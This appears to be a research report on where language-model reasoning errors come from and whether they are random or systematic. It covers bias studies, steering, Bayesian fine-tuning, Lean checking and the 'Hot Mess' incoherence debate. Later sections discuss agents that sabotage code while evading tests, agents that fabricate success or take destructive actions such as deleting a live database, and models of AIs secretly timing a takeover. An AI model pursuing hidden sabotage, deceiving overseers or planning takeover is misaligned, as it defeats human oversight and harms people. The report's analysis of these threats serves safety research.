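An agent whose program crashes can often repair the fault without knowing what caused it. When an error doesn't cause a crash, someone has to prevent it or catch it from outside, and developers can prevent such errors more easily if they know where they come from.

The errors could come from pretraining, when a model learns to predict text written mostly by people, or from fine-tuning, when it is later trained on instructions paired with good replies and often on human ratings. They could also come from the model's design.

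The evidence that a model's design causes errors is clearest for order effects. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, a restriction known as causal masking. If option A comes first, the model can use A when processing option B, but not the reverse. Song and colleagues cite work showing that this favours some positions regardless of the training text. Causal masking doesn't explain why describing surgery in terms of deaths should change a model's advice about it, which looks more like something the model learned.

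### Swapping the training data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested whether such biases come from pretraining or fine-tuning. The study used two small models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, because their fine-tuning data was public and the finished models showed some biases in opposite directions. In the table, a positive score means a shift in the human direction. Belief bias is the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true.

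| Bias | OLMo, pretrained only | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, pretrained only | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect (overvaluing a sure thing) | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

If the fine-tuning data caused the differences, swapping the data should swap the biases. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each of the two pretrained models on its own dataset and on the other's, three times each with different random settings. They scored the twelve models on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' tests, and checked which models had similar scores.

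The scores clustered more by pretrained model than by fine-tuning data. On a measure that is 1 for tight, separate groups and about 0 for no grouping, sorting by pretrained model gave 0.104, by fine-tuning data 0.028, and at random 0.014. On the certainty effect and belief bias for valid arguments, most models built on OLMo had negative scores and most built on T5 had positive scores, whichever dataset they were fine-tuned on. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

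Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. That is probably right for these models, but the grouping is weak (0.104), and OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in pretraining text. Every score in the table was also within 0.1 of zero before fine-tuning, which complicates the conclusion. Pretraining seems to determine the direction of a model's biases, and fine-tuning seems to make them appear. Or the pretrained models may have understood the questions too poorly to show any consistent bias. Either explanation would fit Cheung and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 showed omission bias only after Meta had trained it as a chatbot.

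These models are small, old and lightly fine-tuned. Developers now do far more training after pretraining, much of it on problems with checkable answers, so pretraining may matter less in models from late 2026.

Later training can also hide a bias in some settings and not in others. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, gave eight older models the same kind of paired problems with no earlier conversation, after a neutral message from a user, and after a message in which the user reasoned in a biased way. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average size of the bias score rose from 0.35 with no conversation to 0.44 after the neutral message, but only to 0.40 after the biased one. The researchers attribute the lower score after the biased message to later training that teaches models to resist bias they can recognise.

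In six of the eight models, bias was higher after the biased message than with no conversation. The scores ignore direction, so part of the increase could be extra scatter. Users who showed a particular bias, such as loss aversion, were no more likely to produce that bias in the model than some other bias. Still, a model that does well on isolated questions may do worse in a conversation. Song and colleagues likewise report that biases reduced in one context often return in another.

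### Telling the model to be rational

An instruction takes almost no effort to add, but the results are uneven. Bini and colleagues found that telling models to decide rationally reduced their biases. In Kraishan's study, an instruction to restate every number removed less than a tenth of the anchoring effect.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, found that the same instruction can help with one bias and make another worse. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on problems from Malberg and colleagues' set, and counted an answer as accurate if it matched the model's answer to the neutral version of the problem. Telling the models to think carefully and use only objective facts raised accuracy on framing problems from 17.7% to 24.3%, but cut it from 42.8% to 21.8% on problems about hyperbolic discounting (overvaluing rewards that come soon). Across all 30 biases,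 accuracy fell by 4.4 points.

The apparent success was with survey questions, where the models chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, against 37% by chance. Their choices depended much less on position when the prompt included a note that the options were in random order. But in Huang and colleagues' example, the prompt with the note also lists the options in a different order. This shuffling could explain much of the improvement, even if the models ignored the note. A model that always answers that living standards will "get better" would pick the first option every time if that answer always came first, but only a third of the time if the three options were in random order.

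### Steering against a bias

Huang and colleagues also tried to remove biases by changing the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If prompts that encourage a bias tend to produce points in one region and prompts that discourage it tend to produce points in another, the line between the two average points gives a direction for that bias.

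The researchers had trouble finding a fair pair of prompts. At first, only one group of prompts contained an instruction to avoid bias. A simple classifier could tell the groups apart over 99% of the time, even in the earliest layers, where the model has hardly begun to process meaning. The researchers realised that it was detecting the instruction. They then gave both groups almost the same guidance, except that one version recommended a shortcut and the other warned against it. The classifier was still right 97.8% of the time on average, but the two versions used different words, so the direction may represent the advice in the prompt rather than the bias itself.

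To steer the model, they subtracted a multiple of that direction while it was answering:

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here h is the layer's list of numbers, v is the direction and α sets the strength. At the settings chosen as best, steering cut the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%.

Steering often made the models much worse at other tasks. Llama lost less than one point on average across 25 tests of other abilities, but that was at a steering strength of 0.1, which reduced bias by only 5% to 9%. The larger reductions in Llama needed strengths of 1.6 to 3. Qwen lost 19 points on average when steered against biases of judgement, and over 50 on a medical exam.

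In early trials, strengths of 3 to 8 removed all the measured bias. But the model's score on a quiz with questions such as "What is the capital of France?" had already fallen to zero at a strength of 1. A model that gives the same useless answer to both versions of a problem would count as unbiased.

The strongest evidence against steering comes from a control experiment in which Huang and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random ones. For biases of judgement, the learned direction lowered Llama's bias score by 0.121, and random directions lowered it by 0.111. Learned and random directions did not differ significantly in any of the eight comparisons, which covered four families of bias in two models. Steering may therefore have worked mainly by disrupting the model, and the experiment gives little reason to think anyone can yet remove a bias this way without damaging other abilities.

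### Learning from an ideal reasoner

Formal education seems to help people reason more consistently. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) suggested that models might need something similar, because prompts helped only in some cases. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried a version of this by training models to imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

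In the task, the model acts as a travel agent for a simulated customer. In each of five rounds, it sees three flights, recommends one and learns which one the customer preferred. The customer has one of 624 possible combinations of fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. An ideal reasoner starts by treating all 624 as equally likely and, after each round, rules out those that would have led to a different choice. By the end, it correctly predicts 81% of the customer's choices among new flights. The models see the same evidence, so missing facts don't explain a score below 81%.

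Most of the models barely improved after the first round. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, while human volunteers improved from 39% to 47%. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often make simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight. Prompting the models to reason step by step made no meaningful difference.

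The researchers then fine-tuned two versions of each of three small models, one on the customers' actual choices and the other on the ideal reasoner's guesses.

| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the ideal reasoner's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The models learned more from the ideal reasoner's guesses, many of them wrong, than from correct answers. This is likely because nothing in the first round shows which flight is correct, so a model trained on correct answers learns to make confident guesses that the evidence doesn't support. The ideal reasoner's guesses always follow from the evidence so far, which gives the model a consistent rule to learn.

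The skill also carried over to other tasks. After Gemma was trained only on flights, its accuracy rose from 37% to 66% on hotels and from 54% to 73% on shopping for real products. The shopping result matters most in practice because shoppers' tastes are too varied for anyone to easily program an ideal reasoner.

The version of Gemma trained on the ideal reasoner's guesses learned something like belief updating, rather than just copying the ideal reasoner's choices. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) read estimates of the customer's preferences from the middle layers of both trained versions. The estimates were closer to the ideal reasoner's in this version, and when the researchers altered them, its recommendations partly changed to match. Its mistakes were also more sensible, as it usually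 leaned towards the ideal reasoner's second choice. No single layer or token accounted for this belief updating.

Even accurate beliefs don't guarantee good decisions. Suppose a false hail warning costs 2 and a missed storm costs 8. A forecaster should then issue a warning whenever the chance of hail is above

$$\frac{2}{2+8} = 20\%$$

A forecaster can correctly put the chance of danger at 30% and still make the wrong decision by giving no warning. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on problems of this kind. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the model's probabilities much more than its decisions. Rewarding good decisions improved its decisions but barely improved its stated probabilities. When they rewarded both, its probabilities and decisions both improved.

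Sun and colleagues also tested newer models without extra training. GPT-5.5 and several others made no errors on the simplest problems when they could think first. On more complex problems, the remaining errors were mostly in the probabilities. Some of those errors may be due to a missing fact, because the prompt didn't include how the pieces of evidence combined.

### Calculators, votes and second looks

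Software can take over part of the reasoning. Qiu and colleagues generally got better results when models rated a customer's preferences and a program chose the flight from those ratings than when the models chose directly. A calculator prevents arithmetic slips, but it doesn't help if the model gives it the wrong problem. The doctor who answers 0.1% by multiplying 0.001 by 1, for example, has done the arithmetic correctly. A program can also be too rigid. Real people's choices often contradicted their stated preferences, and on those choices the models trained on the ideal reasoner's guesses did better than the ideal reasoner itself.

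Another common remedy is to ask a model the same question many times and combine the answers. This works on scatter, which varies from one attempt to the next, but not on systematic error. If each answer is off by b on average and the answers vary independently with a standard deviation of σ, the typical error of an average of n answers is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Suppose a model would recommend spending 45% of a budget, but an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls its average answer up to 60%. If the standard deviation of its answers (σ) is 10 points, a single answer is typically off by 18 points and an average of 25 answers by 15. Averaging more answers cannot bring the typical error below 15. Without the irrelevant number, averaging 25 answers would have cut the typical error from 10 points to 2.

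Majority voting can reduce accuracy on questions a model usually gets wrong. For a yes-or-no question, a majority vote of 101 independent answers is right about 98% of the time if the model answers correctly 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if it answers correctly 40% of the time. Jev gave the wrong answer to the edited conjunction problem in all 500 runs, so any majority vote among those runs would also be wrong.

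Itzhak and colleagues' repeated training runs provide some evidence that biases survive this kind of pooling. The averaged bias scores of three separately trained copies correlated with the original model's scores at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Pooling different models helps only if their errors differ, and in Kraishan's tests all seven models shifted towards the anchor.

A model that reviews its own work may repeat its original mistake. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, rechecked its giraffe estimate repeatedly and ended up rationalizing the number it favored. Review is more useful when the reviewer has a different task from the author. In Shin's study, a model told to look for omissions in another model's report identified the dangerous finding in every scenario it reviewed.

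### Reliable checkers

How good a reviewer has to be depends on how often the work is right, and Bayes' rule gives the answer. Suppose a model attempts a very hard proof and succeeds once in 1,000 tries. A reviewer approves every correct proof but also approves 5% of the wrong ones. These are the same numbers as in the diagnosis question, so an approved proof has only a 2% chance of being correct. If the reviewer wrongly approves one bad proof in a million, the chance becomes

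$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.000001} \approx 99.9\%$$

The model is just as unreliable in both cases, and only the quality of the checking has changed.

Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, gives mathematicians a checker of this quality. A small core program checks every step and accepts it only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved. An author can write "it clearly follows that" in an ordinary paper and be wrong, but Lean rejects an invalid step however plausible it sounds. A model can therefore try thousands of approaches, most of them mistaken, and keep the one that passes.

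People can trust a machine-checked proof without first settling whether the model that found it reasons well in general. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how long it takes to solve logic puzzles with yes-or-no variables. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof, and that researchers found simpler proofs within days. The next month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions in Lean, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

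People still have to check that the statement in Lean means what they intend. If someone defined running time incorrectly, Lean could certify a valid proof of a different theorem. But reading a statement and its definitions is usually much easier than checking a long proof.

Most work can't be checked the way Lean checks proofs. Tests can catch many faults in a program, but only the ones they cover. A budget recommendation, a diagnosis or a research plan may have no automatic check. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that AI benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, which is one reason models can look better on them than in real work.

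Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) describes the second round of tests in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models in that round met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the grading scale and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

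On the research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, had trouble identifying the most important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. With Lean, a bad first attempt does little harm because the checker will reject it. But if a model has to choose the best of several drafts and favours its own work over something better, producing more drafts won't fix the problem. Epoch had people grade the work by hand.

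## Are the errors consistent or random, and why does it matter for safety?

Combining many answers from a model reduces random error but not systematic error. The distinction also matters for safety because many researchers fear misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. To do harm that way, a system has to err consistently in the same direction over a long series of actions, and a system whose errors are mostly random would struggle to do that.

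In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of models' error is random rather than consistent, and found that the random share grows as models reason and act for longer. They suggest that future failures may therefore resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The work was done through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

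### An earlier survey

The idea comes from Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who also co-wrote the paper. He noticed that arguments about misaligned superintelligence assume a smarter machine will also be more single-minded. People are the smartest creatures known, but they change their minds and undermine their own plans.

To test the assumption, he asked scientists he knew to list 60 machine learning models, organisms, famous people and institutions. Five people ranked the list by intelligence. Six others ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal explains what each entity does. He didn't tell them his hypothesis. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence in all three groups: living creatures, organisations and machine learning models.

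Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study and listed several reasons for doubt. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question about coherence differently. Smarter entities might also look less coherent because people can't follow their plans. For example, a crow could be as purposeful as a sea anemone and still seem more erratic.

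Readers raised further problems with the survey, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, in an online discussion. One suggested that the raters were really judging simplicity. An oak tree seems coherent because its behaviour is easy to describe, but an oak that needs water won't pull a lever to get it. Another pointed out that the list contained well-known organisations. An organisation can become well known by being clever or by being well coordinated, and those that are neither are rarely listed, which would make the two qualities look opposed even if they were unrelated. A third argued that training should favour systems that are both intelligent and coherent, because companies train AI systems to get things done and that takes both qualities.

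The survey therefore says more about how people use the word "coherent" than about machines. Hägele and colleagues replaced the rankings with a measurement.

### Measuring error-incoherence

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from scatter. The researchers give a model the same question many times and compute

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

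Each answer to a multiple-choice question becomes a list of numbers, with 1 for the option the model chose and 0 for the others. Averaging the lists gives the share of attempts in which the model chose each option. Bias² is the squared distance between that average and the correct answer's list. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual lists and that average.

Suppose a model chooses the right option 40% of the time and each of two wrong options 30% of the time. Then

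$$\text{bias}^2 = (1-0.4)^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.54$$

$$\text{variance} = 1 - (0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^2) = 0.66$$

and error-incoherence is 0.66/1.20, or 0.55. The table compares this with some other cases.

| Right answers | Wrong answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% on each of two options | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 40% | 60% on one option | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
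| 95% | 5% on one option | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.95 |
| 25% | 25% on each of three options | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0% | 100% on one option | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same error rate, but the measure is lower when the wrong answers agree with each other.

The 95% row is odder. When all the wrong answers fall on one option, error-incoherence equals the share of right answers, so it rises as errors become rare. Hägele and colleagues say a score of 1 means that errors are random, but a model that guesses blindly among four options scores only 0.50. To reach 0.9 on a question scored this way, a model must be right at least 80% of the time.

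This matters less for a whole exam than for one question, because the researchers average bias² and variance over many questions before dividing, so a question that the model rarely gets wrong adds little to either. For their main exam results, they also asked models to give a probability for each option and measured distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of squared error. Squared error showed the same trends.

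Other researchers score repeated attempts in a way that gives the 95% model a very different grade. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use

$$(2p - 1)^2$$

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The result is 1 for a model that always succeeds or always fails, 0 for one that succeeds half the time, and 0.81 for one that succeeds 95% of the time. The same model is therefore quite consistent by their measure and almost wholly incoherent by the other, because their measure covers all the attempts and error-incoherence describes only the make-up of the failures. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases.

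### What the experiments found

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which were current reasoning models then but have since been replaced. The tests included graduate-level science questions from GPQA and questions on 57 subjects from MMLU. To test the models as agents, the researchers used SWE-bench, which has real programming problems and automatic tests of each solution. They also asked questions about safety, such as how the model felt about being switched off.

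The researchers collected at least 30 answers or runs for each item. On SWE-bench, where a test either passes or fails, error-incoherence is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen failed test would have passed on another run.

In every model and on every type of task, error-incoherence was higher where models had reasoned for longer or taken more actions. The formula alone doesn't explain this, because accuracy was lower on the exam questions that took the most reasoning, and lower accuracy tends to reduce the squared-error score. The safety questions gave noisier results. In one extreme case, which the researchers chose for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on nearly every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

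The effect of model size depended on how much reasoning a question took. The researchers sorted MMLU questions by how long one of the Qwen3 models had reasoned about them, then compared models of different sizes. The larger models' errors were more consistent on questions that took little reasoning, but less consistent on the group that took the most. Both bias and variance fell as models grew, but in that last group bias fell faster than variance.

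*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a blog post, accuses the paper of selective emphasis. For Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the fifth, which held the hardest questions. The complaint is fair, since the abstract singles out the settings where larger models were more incoherent. The hardest questions matter most for a forecast about harder work, but a slight rise in one group is weak evidence for one.

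The clearest effect of size came from a toy experiment. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. They started each network from 4,096 different places and recorded where it ended up. As the networks got larger, their average error shrank much more than the scatter around it. The researchers infer that the networks learned the right target faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

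The blog post objects that small networks missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they were inclined towards a wrong target. Another difficulty is that the networks always took the step they rated most likely, so two runs from the same place would have been identical. The scatter in this experiment therefore comes from different starting points, while in the language model tests it comes from repeated attempts at one question.

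The researchers also averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini. As statistical theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias did not change. For the model in the table's top row, averaging ten answers would cut error-incoherence from 0.55 to 0.11. Agents can rarely use this method, because actions such as deleting a file can't be averaged.

### Long reasoning or hard questions?

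Models reason for longer about harder questions, so the length of the reasoning may only reflect difficulty. To check, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but answers in the longer half varied much more. The same pattern appeared on SWE-bench when the researchers divided agents' runs by number of actions.

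That rules out differences between questions, but another explanation is possible. On many exam questions, short plausible arguments may exist for only one or two of the options, and the rest may need longer ones. Long attempts would then end in more varied answers whichever model wrote them.

Changing the length of the reasoning on purpose is more informative. Raising the models' reasoning budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning itself made errors less consistent, error-incoherence should have risen. It seems likelier that a model having difficulty both writes more and gives less predictable answers.

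*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) supports this reading. It found that the more a model's answers changed when a problem was altered slightly, the harder other models tended to find that problem. In the part of the study that went beyond mathematics, this link held in all nine combinations of model and task. Some of a model's inconsistency therefore seems to come from the problem.

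The forecast can still hold despite this objection, because harder tasks will bring both longer reasoning and more random errors, whether the difficulty or the length causes the errors. But the objection weakens any claim that longer reasoning itself makes a model erratic.

### A disputed word

In everyday English, an incoherent person contradicts themselves and can't stick to a plan. The blog post argues that the original paper switched between this meaning and the technical one. In its example, a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model is almost never wrong, yet its error-incoherence would be almost exactly 1. By the same measure, a broken program that always prints the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent.

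Hägele and colleagues reply that they deliberately separated the type of error from the amount. Total error falls as models improve, and they wanted to know what the remaining failures would look like. This is reasonable to measure, but it means a high score doesn't show how capable or single-minded a model is when it succeeds.

In a comment on the blog post, one of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The researcher also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The team then revised its own account of the work.

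| Original wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|
| "Incoherence" | "Error incoherence" |
| The results "are evidence" that failures may look like accidents | The results "are a piece of evidence" |
| "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" | "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent" |
| "This shifts alignment priorities" | "We should worry relatively more about reward hacking" |
| A warning that unpredictable AI is still dangerous | A statement that the method needs well-defined correct answers |

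Most of these changes are improvements, though unfortunately the limitation replaced the warning when there was room for both. The later conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* keeps the central prediction that AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) worries about that prediction and expects it to influence regulation. She describes a model whose answers drift gradually away from reality, all in one direction, while it continues to pass its usual checks. In principle the measure would detect this, because errors that lean one way add to bias, though Kinne presents it as a failure the measure misses. In practice, someone has to compare the model's answers with up-to-date correct ones, which nobody has in much real work. Kinne founded a business around a method for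 detecting this sort of drift, so she has an interest in the problem being serious.

### Different failures in one number

Error-incoherence also groups together failures that need different remedies. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant, made by the software company Replit, that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. An agent could do this because it lost track of an instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier, because it never checked which database it was connected to, or because it understood the situation and went ahead anyway. Any of these failures would give the same error-incoherence score if it happened in one run out of ten.

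An experimenter could tell them apart by repeating the instruction just before the risky step, or by prompting the agent to check the database first. If the agent still failed after both changes, the problem would more likely be its priorities. Serval's ledger experiment shows that such tests can work, since regular reminders of the true count corrected all 20 runs.

Whether errors look random or systematic also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. For the exam questions, Hägele and colleagues used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three answers with each. Suppose one set always leads a model to option A and another always leads it to option B. Pooling the answers would make the model look erratic, even though anyone who knew which set was in the prompt could predict its answer. The same can happen with anchoring. The models Kraishan tested moved towards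 whatever arbitrary number was in the prompt, so varying that number at random would make a consistent bias look like random error.

This single-number measure can be useful without identifying a cause, for example by indicating whether trying again is likely to help. But studies that examine what happens during each run give a fuller picture, and they find both consistent and random failures. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examined repeated runs by agents from 11 model families. When a model failed a task every time, it tended to take the same wrong path. When it succeeded only sometimes, its tool choices varied the most, and it usually drifted off course gradually. METR's results for GPT-5 were similarly mixed, and it failed some tasks on every attempt.

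Scattered results can have a common cause. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) catalogues 12,712 faults in 800 analyses of agents' work on research tasks. The most common, found in 82.5% of the analyses, was "uncorrected self-awareness", in which an agent notices a problem but does not fix it. The eight systems tested shared the main patterns. An agent with this weakness might produce a different wrong result each time, so its errors would look random to anyone who saw only the results.

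### From answers to goals

*The Hot Mess of AI* provides good evidence that models' wrong answers vary more on tasks that take them longer. It is weak evidence about goals, because models can make scattered or consistent errors whether or not they have a steady goal.

Suppose an agent aims to sabotage every program it writes, and ten tests check each program, one for each feature. To avoid suspicion, it breaks one randomly chosen feature per run, so each test passes 90% of the time. Its error-incoherence is 0.9, which looks like a hot mess, although it pursued the same aim in every run. Jev gave the same wrong answer to the edited conjunction problem 500 times out of 500, so its error-incoherence was zero. Hägele and colleagues compare that score to classic misalignment, but there is no reason to think Jev was pursuing any aim.

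The saboteur would look perfectly consistent if the experimenter scored whether the program was sabotaged, but the experimenter would have to suspect sabotage first. A system that hides its aims during testing may make no relevant errors. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong goals may still act helpfully because doing so serves those goals. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method reveals little about hidden objectives.

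The measure also compares separate runs, whereas pursuing a goal takes consistency within one run. A model could choose a different bad plan in each run and follow it to the end. The researcher who replied to the blog post said the team had not studied consistency within a single run. Errors within a run can be very persistent, as they were when Serval planted a false count in the ledger.

Wrong goals can stay just as common while random errors make up a growing share of failures. For example, a model might steadily pursue a wrong goal in 1 of every 1,000 runs, however hard the task is. If ordinary blunders cause 1% of runs to fail on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones, wrong goals account for 9% of the failures on easy tasks and only 0.5% on hard ones, even though the danger they pose per run is the same.

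Still, the results are some evidence that wrong goals don't cause most failures on hard tasks. A competent system with a wrong goal will often fail in the same way each time. In a well-known experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran to the right-hand end anyway. If goals like that caused most of the failures, the failures should look more alike than they do. But a science exam gives a model little reason to act on strange goals, so this evidence covers only the failures people see now, in settings where wrong goals would seldom show.

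Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect random errors. A language model is a dynamical system, which moves from state to state by a rule, and very few such systems move steadily towards a fixed target. The objection in the blog post is that very few of them write grammatical English either, yet language models do because developers train them to. Developers are now putting the same effort into getting agents to finish long tasks. The length of task that agents can complete has grown so quickly that it would be unwise to rely on their remaining too disorganised to pursue a goal.

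The paper limits its accident forecast to goals that nobody trained for. Hägele and colleagues split systematic error into two gaps, one between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the other between that objective and what the developers wanted. Better training should reduce random error and bring behaviour closer to the objective, but it can't correct an objective that was wrong from the start. The researchers therefore expect systematic error to dominate when developers reward the wrong thing. They believed their own tasks didn't have this problem, so their experiments did not test that case.

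*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) collected 2,620 agent runs in which people had labelled every step as correct or incorrect. Some runs that counted as solved included irreversible, destructive actions, and a recurring group of agents fabricated success. If a test checks only the final result and that result passes, neither kind of misbehaviour counts as an error, so error-incoherence can't be used to tell whether the misbehaviour was random or deliberate.

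## Would persistent errors keep an AI from doing serious harm?

An AI with a steady harmful goal still needs a workable plan and good judgement about when to begin. If it gets either wrong, it may fail, and a failed attempt could warn people in time to stop the next one. The blogger titotal (2024) makes this case in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, named after a video game player who charges in before his team is ready and gets them all killed.

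### The most overconfident AI goes first

titotal imagines 1,000 AIs that are all secretly planning to take over the world. None of them can wait forever, because people might discover it or a rival AI might destroy it. Each one therefore estimates how many years of preparation it needs for a good chance of winning, say 80%, and attacks when that time is up. The true figure is 10 years. The estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 2 years.

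Most of these AIs would attack at roughly the right time, but the first attack would come from the one with the lowest estimate of that time. In titotal's simulations, the first attack most often comes at about 3.8 years, far too early to have a good chance of succeeding.

An estimate below five years is 2.5 standard deviations under the average, and any one AI has only a 0.62% chance of making it. The chance that none of the 1,000 does is

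$$(1 - 0.0062)^{1000} \approx 0.002$$

so at least one AI will almost certainly attack within five years. For n independent estimates with average μ and standard deviation σ, the first attack comes on average at

$$\mu - \sigma m_n, \qquad m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx$$

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a random draw from it falls below x. On average, the most extreme of n draws lies mₙ standard deviations from the mean. For 1,000 draws, mₙ is 3.24, which gives 10 − 2 × 3.24, or about 3.5 years. This is slightly earlier than titotal's 3.8 because an occasional very low estimate pulls the average down.

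The most common time for the first attack rises to 7.5 years with only ten AIs, titotal found. With three, the first attack sometimes comes on time, because there is a one in eight chance that all three estimates are at least 10 years.

### When the AIs share a mistake

titotal expects many different AIs, trained in different ways, and lets each one err independently. Copies of a single model would probably misjudge their chances in much the same way. Different models can share errors too, as when all seven in Kraishan's tests shifted towards the anchor.

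The following extension is this report's own calculation, not titotal's. Split each AI's error into a part S that all of them share and a part eᵢ of its own, both drawn from the standard bell curve. If ρ is the correlation between any two estimates, AI number i attacks at

$$T_i = 10 + 2\left(\sqrt{\rho}\, S + \sqrt{1-\rho}\; e_i\right)$$

The shared part moves every estimate by the same amount and averages out to zero over many runs. Only the individual parts put one AI ahead of the others, so the average time of the first attack becomes

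$$10 - 2\sqrt{1-\rho}\; m_n$$

| Number of AIs | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.3 years | 8.8 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 8.0 |

A thousand AIs whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 give less warning than ten AIs whose errors are independent. In about one run in seven, the first attack takes 10 years or more to come, which practically never happens when the errors of 1,000 AIs are independent. People also have less time to react, because the first attack comes about two years before the average one, compared with six and a half years when the errors are independent.

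An attack after eight years of preparation may also succeed. titotal's model doesn't include how quickly an AI's chance of winning falls when it attacks early, but attacking two years too early presumably lowers that chance much less than attacking six years too early.

A correlation of 0.9 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how closely AIs would agree on such an estimate. But if most AIs are copies of a few models, the number of AIs is a poor guide to how much warning people will get.

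### Waiting for the right moment

Some people who expect no warning before an AI takeover distinguish three skills: taking over, deceiving people, and knowing whether a takeover would work. They argue that if AIs become good at the last two before they can take over, they will keep quiet until they can win. One analogy in this debate is a ship's crew planning a mutiny. The captain may not see a failed attempt first, because sensible mutineers wait until enough of the crew is on their side.

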